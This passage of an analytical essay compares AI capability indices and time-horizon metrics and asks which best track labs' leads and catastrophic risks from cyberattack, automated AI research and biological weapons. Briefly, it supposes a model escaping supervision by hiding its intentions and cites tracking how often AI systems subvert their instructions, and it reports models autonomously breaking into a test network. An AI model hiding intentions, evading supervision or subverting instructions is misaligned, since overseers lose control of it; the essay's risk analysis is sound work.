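| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 min | 113 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 h | 12.0 h |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 78 min | 39 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.1 h | 5.8 h |

All three Claude models did better than predicted and both Gemini models did worse. Epoch AI's own prediction for Gemini 3 Pro was also too high. According to Aigazine, it ranked the model first at 4.9 hours, but METR measured just under four hours for it and more than five for Claude Opus 4.5. Six models are a small sample, but errors that favour the same lab each time are more likely to reflect differences in skill than noise. The ECI's mix of benchmarks probably understates Claude's strength at agentic work.

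In February 2026, before METR had published results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, a forecaster tried to improve on this. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data, refitted the index on ten tests of agentic work and difficult reasoning, and related the new scores to METR's horizons for eight models released since o3. The fit gave stronger models more weight. Separate fits predicted the 50% and 80% horizons.

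The fit closely matched METR's figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. Among the earlier models, Anthropic's did slightly worse than their scores predicted, and several of OpenAI's did better. Choosing mostly agentic tests therefore removed the ECI's apparent bias against Claude, and perhaps reversed it.

The new models were harder to predict because they had few scores in common. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the one benchmark both labs had reported, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Opus 4.6 scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that was the hardest benchmark in the fit. That one result pushed the predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 far above the one for GPT-5.3 Codex.

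The forecaster suspected that both labs had published their most flattering results, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Those figures would have put Anthropic about a week ahead. A poll of the forecaster's followers had put OpenAI slightly ahead, with 8.7 hours to Anthropic's 7.9.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including another very high one on ARC-AGI-2. Because two models had now done so well on ARC-AGI-2, the fit's estimate of its difficulty fell, while the estimate for the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had new results. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

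METR's results reversed that order. Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon was 5.8 hours, about half of Opus 4.6's, so the prediction was too high by more than three months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro had fallen 18.5% short of its prediction, and the forecaster expected a similar shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lowering the prediction by 18.5% still gives nine hours, which is too high by more than two months of progress. Correcting for past errors would have made the forecasts for the other two labs worse. Anthropic's earlier models had fallen short of their predictions and OpenAI's had exceeded them, but Opus 4.6 did much better than predicted and GPT-5.3 Codex did worse.

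The pace of the whole frontier is easier to predict. A time horizon calculated from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace at the time. But the WeirdML horizons were almost four times as long as METR's. Two metrics can therefore show a similar pace of progress but differ on how long a task a particular model can do, or on which lab is ahead.

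### What explains the disagreements

Two metrics can give different estimates of a lead because they test different skills or were run on different releases or settings, because of noise, or because of how an analyst converts the scores into months. The table shows estimates of how much each cause contributed to one large disagreement at each date.

| | June 2025: Google against OpenAI, ECI and METR | February 2026: Anthropic against OpenAI, ECI and METR | Autumn 2026: Google against OpenAI, Artificial Analysis and Arena |
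|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 2.9 months | 4.8 months | About 5 months or more |
| Different releases | Hides 1.0 month | 2.5 months | None |
| Different skills or preferences | About 2.5 months | Up to 2.3 months | At least 3.5 months |
| Noise | About 1.4 months | Up to 2.3 months | Up to 1.5 months |
| Effect of another conversion | 3.7 months more | 3.5 months more | From 3 months less to 3 months more |

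The June 2025 column first pairs the ECI score of Gemini's March version with METR's result for the June version, which is an easy mistake to make. This gives lags of 2.1 months on the ECI and 5.0 months on METR's measure. Using the June version for both increases the disagreement to 3.9 months. Gemini's SWE-bench score implies a 50-minute horizon, which would put it 3.5 months behind o3, 2.5 months more than the ECI does. Weakness at software therefore probably explains about 2.5 months of the disagreement. The remaining 1.4 months could be noise or something particular to METR's tasks. Noise could plausibly be nearly that large, since GPT-5's horizon might have been 161 minutes instead of 137 without spurious failures, a difference of 0.9 months.

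In February 2026, more than half of the disagreement between the two metrics came from using a different OpenAI model for each. If GPT-5.2 represents OpenAI on both, Anthropic leads by 1.4 months on the ECI and 3.7 months on METR's tasks, a difference of 2.3 months. The few research-engineering tasks that raised Opus 4.6's horizon could account for all of that difference, and there are too few of them to tell whether the model's results reflect skill or luck.

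Using GPT-5.3 Codex on both metrics would instead leave a disagreement of at least 4.8 months, because METR gave it a shorter time horizon than GPT-5.2. The use of different releases would then explain none of the disagreement. Model settings also add some uncertainty, because METR ran GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, while Epoch AI gives each model one score for all its settings.

For autumn 2026, both metrics cover the same two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra. Google was one month ahead on the Artificial Analysis index and about six months or more ahead on Arena. The error in the Arena gap is probably about one and a half months, so at least three and a half months of the difference between the two leads comes from the difference between what voters like and what the index tests. The six-month estimate is based on the average pace at which Arena's top rating rises. Google's Arena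 lead would be only three to four months at that autumn's faster pace, and more than nine months if measured from the date the frontier passed OpenAI's level.

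## Which metric matters for catastrophic risk

A catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control, requires particular abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A lab's lead affects the risk if it makes one of those abilities available earlier or to more people. To judge risk, we should therefore measure those abilities as directly as we can. A model's popularity and exam results are useful only as indirect evidence of them.

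A longer lead can also reduce risk if it gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. If criminals get a model with the same hacking skills six months later, those organisations will have had six months to prepare, whereas publishing the model's weights on the first day would have given them no time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster AI progress could do more harm or less depending on whether defences arrive before the attacks they counter. Estimating risk therefore requires both a measure of the dangerous ability and the dates on which different people get access to it.

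### Cyberattack

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI measured exploitation with its Cyber ECI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The difference suggests that Anthropic led OpenAI by about four months, but the intervals overlap, so the size of that lead is very uncertain. Epoch AI still judges Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

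The general ECI, which has no score for Mythos Preview, put OpenAI five months ahead at the end of April. Anyone who used that index to decide which company's models posed the greater hacking risk would have wrongly picked OpenAI.

Epoch found two reasons why some people had mistakenly argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't have shown a large gap.

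Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because weaker models can all score zero. CyScenarioBench asks models to carry out long hacking jobs from start to finish. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, completed 37% of them, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview and 17% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. A zero doesn't show how far behind a model is, because a model that nearly completes every job gets the same score as one that can't start. Going from zero to 20% might take Google a small improvement or a very large one.

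Epoch could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This increase may overstate the advance in capability, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with the same tool.

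The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos probably improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. So the seven-month figure applies only to exploitation. Defenders with a long list of suspected flaws may still benefit a great deal from these improvements, because a person has to spend time checking each flaw.

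The Cyber ECI also covers attack far better than defence. Only one of its benchmarks is explicitly defensive, so a high score doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a model.

Simulated company networks are closer to a real attack because the model has to complete every stage. In April, Mythos Preview finished one built by the UK's AI Security Institute in three of ten attempts. No other model had finished it. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed its design, and the institute had not planted a way in.

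GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model that summer, never succeeded.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is strong evidence about what the models can do, but weaker evidence about what a member of the public could do with them. All 12 attempts succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. Since the institute tested only OpenAI's models, the result can't show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic or Google.

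### AI that speeds up AI research

A model that could do AI research well could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. METR's time horizons are the closest public measure of this ability, because many of the tasks are in software engineering and machine learning. But a program can check the answers to those tasks, while researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth trying.

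Kinniment and colleagues included some of that work in their November 2026 update. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the models are improving. On the design exercise, METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

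Ratings like these can't give a lead in months. They also make a lead in time horizons harder to interpret. A lab whose models have twice its rival's time horizon has a large advantage if research depends mainly on well-specified coding, but the advantage may be small if the bottleneck is choosing what to work on. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

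OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. Its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but their success rate varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

Measuring how much AI speeds up a lab's research avoids some of these problems. This measure includes the effects of poor judgement, limited computing power and time spent correcting mistakes, even if no one has written a test for them. It can also include the effects of unreleased models. A difference in research speed also changes future leads. A lab that is three months behind but improves at twice its rival's pace catches up in three months.

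According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates Anthropic's speed-up at about 2 times but wouldn't be surprised if it were near 1.3 or 3. A lab three months behind a rival that kept to the old pace would catch up in ten months if it worked at 1.3 times that pace, and in six weeks at 3 times. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

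The speed-up is hard to measure well. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report and thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier studies had found that people judge this kind of thing badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

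Counting code has a different weakness. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a rise in code output needn't mean an equal rise in the speed of research, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A standard formula shows why:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ k)

Here c is the share of research time spent coding and k is how many times faster AI makes the coding. If coding takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the speed of research. The formula is too pessimistic because researchers can reorganise their work to do more of whatever has become faster, but they may also write a lot of code they would once have thought not worth the effort. OpenAI made a similar concession in September, writing that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of researchers' activity.

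Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, including how researchers spend their time, how much spending goes to computing instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They also want labs to compare how much safety research and capabilities research have each sped up. A lab that doubled the speed of both would create a different risk from one that doubled only the speed of capabilities research.

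Outsiders can't yet use these measures to rank the labs, because METR and OpenAI measured different things and much of METR's evidence is secret. METR's estimate also relies heavily on AECI, a composite index, so in practice a direct measure of speed-up still needs a general score to show how fast the models are improving.

### Biological weapons

The closest thing to a ranking of AI models by biological risk is a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and collaborators published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38%.

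The ECI gives the same order, with o3 about two months ahead of the version of Gemini available then. This is only weak evidence that biology tests rank labs as general indices do, because the gap of six percentage points on the biology test is about one and a half times the sampling error. The order also matters less than both models scoring well above the experts. If the test really measured the ability to help someone make a weapon, two labs would already have had models with that ability, and a six-point lead would hardly change the risk.

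Uplift trials measure that ability more directly, by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and a plan that scores well may fail in a laboratory.

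*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested that last step. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to virus work. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

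Models that beat virologists on a written test gave novices little detectable help in a lab trial, which is a good reason not to treat a lead on written tests as a lead in dangerous ability. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the result doesn't justify dismissing the danger in late 2026.

Neither trial can rank the labs, because Anthropic compared only its own models and the laboratory trial compared novices with AI to novices without it. A trial that could distinguish between two leading labs' models would need far more people, since even the difference between AI and no AI was too small to detect with 153 novices.

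### Thresholds and leads

A small improvement at each stage of a task can turn a model that nearly always fails the whole task into one that usually succeeds. Suppose an attack has 20 stages and the model must complete all of them. If it succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, it completes the attack 12% of the time. At 97% per stage it completes the attack 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A benchmark that scored each stage separately would show the improvement from 90% to 99% as a rise of only nine points.

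Once a model has some chance of completing an attack, repeated attempts can make success likely with little extra effort. A model that succeeds 12% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 72% of the time, provided that failures don't alert anyone. So going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding may increase the risk most, and a later improvement from 80% to 95% may add much less.

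On Zero Energy, the institute's network, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. Yet when Astra came out, it had the same score as Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. Its general ECI was about five points higher, equivalent to four months of progress, but nobody could have predicted a change from zero to 100% from that increase.

In the spring, Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but had crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability became frightening. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* also describes a "dangerous threshold effect". Epoch's evidence on exploitation fits this view, though the curl result is a reason not to assume that every ability jumps at once.

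The companies' own safety policies use such thresholds. The examples in the table come from their 2025 policies, except for Anthropic's research threshold, which Naam describes in November 2026. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's names for two levels of danger.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
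| Cyberattack | No formal threshold | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress | Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

A lab in third place can cross one of these thresholds even if the leader on every public index has not, because none of them depends on a general score or on a rival's models. In May 2025, Anthropic became the first of the three to tighten its safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed its biological threshold. OpenAI took a similar step in July, and Google reported an early warning in August. Soon after its release, Opus 4 was nearly four months behind OpenAI's best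 model on the ECI. One weakness of using the companies' decisions as a metric is that Anthropic may have acted first because it was more cautious, rather than because its model was more dangerous.

The same evidence can also lead to different conclusions under different thresholds. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.3 to 3, includes Anthropic's twofold threshold but is well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Anthropic could therefore be past its own threshold but not close to OpenAI's.

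Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed this with less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A threshold can help decide when to act, but it would be a mistake to treat a model just below it as safe.

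When a test has a clear threshold, people know what to do about the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A hospital or an electricity company wouldn't know what to do about a five-point rise on the ECI.

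### What general indices add

Tests of dangerous abilities cover only the dangers that someone has thought of and been able to test. A catastrophe could come from an ability that no one tests for, or from a combination of ordinary ones. For example, in a loss of control, a model that escaped supervision might need skill at planning, persuasion, programming and hiding its intentions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists developing better predictors of such abilities among its aims, so METR didn't regard the existing measures as good enough. A broad index also gives some information about these abilities, at least if one underlying ability drives most others.

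Broad indices also have less noise than a single hacking test, which may consist of a dozen runs. The 90% interval for Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI was ten months wide, compared with about five and a half months for Claude Fable 5 on the general ECI. These intervals measure slightly different things, but the comparison gives some idea of how much less precise a narrower measure is.

A general index also covers more developers. Epoch can put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many smaller developers on one scale, including those that would never invite a government institute to test their models without safeguards. A general index may be the only measure with enough data to address questions such as when downloadable models will match today's best closed ones.

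These are good reasons to use a general index as an alarm. When a model scores well above all earlier ones, testers should check it for dangerous abilities, even if they have no reason to suspect one. But as GPT-6 Astra shows, they should still run the hacking tests when a model's score on one index is flat.

When a known danger has a decent test, that test should usually get more weight than a measure of general ability, even though it is noisier. A precise estimate of general ability can still be a bad estimate of hacking ability. General measures deserve relatively more weight for biological weapons, because the direct evidence is older and compares few labs. A lead in general ability at least suggests which models testers should examine first.

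### Rankings as a spur to racing

A metric can affect risk without measuring dangerous capabilities. If a lab loses first place in an arena rating and responds by spending less time on safety tests, the rating has affected risk, even if voters only chose the model they found more charming.

Meta's private testing on Arena and its customised version of Llama 4 are good evidence that labs care about rankings. That work had little to do with dangerous abilities, but Meta evidently thought it was worth the staff time and computing power.

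A stronger sign of racing came in December 2025. Two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on several leaderboards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects, according to press reports. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month. Altman was also worried about Google's growing number of users, so the rankings may have been only part of his reason. It's also unclear whether OpenAI shortened its safety testing, or whether it had already planned the release.

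Investors react to news about who is ahead, but it's hard to separate the effect of benchmark scores from that of other news the same day. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Few investors would have taken the model seriously without those scores, but they were probably reacting more to reports of how cheaply DeepSeek had trained it, which threatened Nvidia's chip sales. Some people also bet on the rankings in prediction markets that use Arena's text leaderboard to decide which company has the best model. These bets show that people treat the leaderboard as a record of who is winning, though the sums are tiny compared with the labs' budgets.

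METR's time horizons attract attention too. Witkin notes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared the graph widely, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Such attention can discourage racing as well as encourage it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report on METR's findings at Anthropic, put the findings in the context of demands to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

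Headline rankings probably add some pressure to release models quickly, but the evidence doesn't show how much, or how often that pressure compromises safety. Records of how long each lab tested its models before and after a rival overtook it would be much better evidence than any leaderboard.
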